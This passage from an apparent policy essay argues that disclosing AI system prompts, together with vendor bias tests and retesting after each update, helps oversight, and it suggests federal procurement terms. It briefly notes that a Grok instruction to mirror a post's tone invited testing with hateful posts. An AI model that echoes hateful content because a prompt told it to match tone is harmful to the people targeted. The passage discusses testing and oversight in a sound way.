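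Disclosing a prompt can also help testers choose what to test. Anyone who had read the instruction telling Grok to reflect the tone of a post would have had an obvious reason to test it with hateful posts.

These are arguments for requiring the prompt together with tests, which is close to what Neumann and colleagues recommend. They describe disclosure as a starting point and want companies to record versions of their prompts and evaluate how instructions from different parties interact. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* similarly calls for evidence of how reliably a prompt produces the intended behaviour, with new tests after every update. A federal agency could ask for most of this now. It could request the prompt and the vendor's bias tests under OMB's optional list, and require in the contract that the vendor run the tests with that prompt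 and repeat them whenever the prompt changes.
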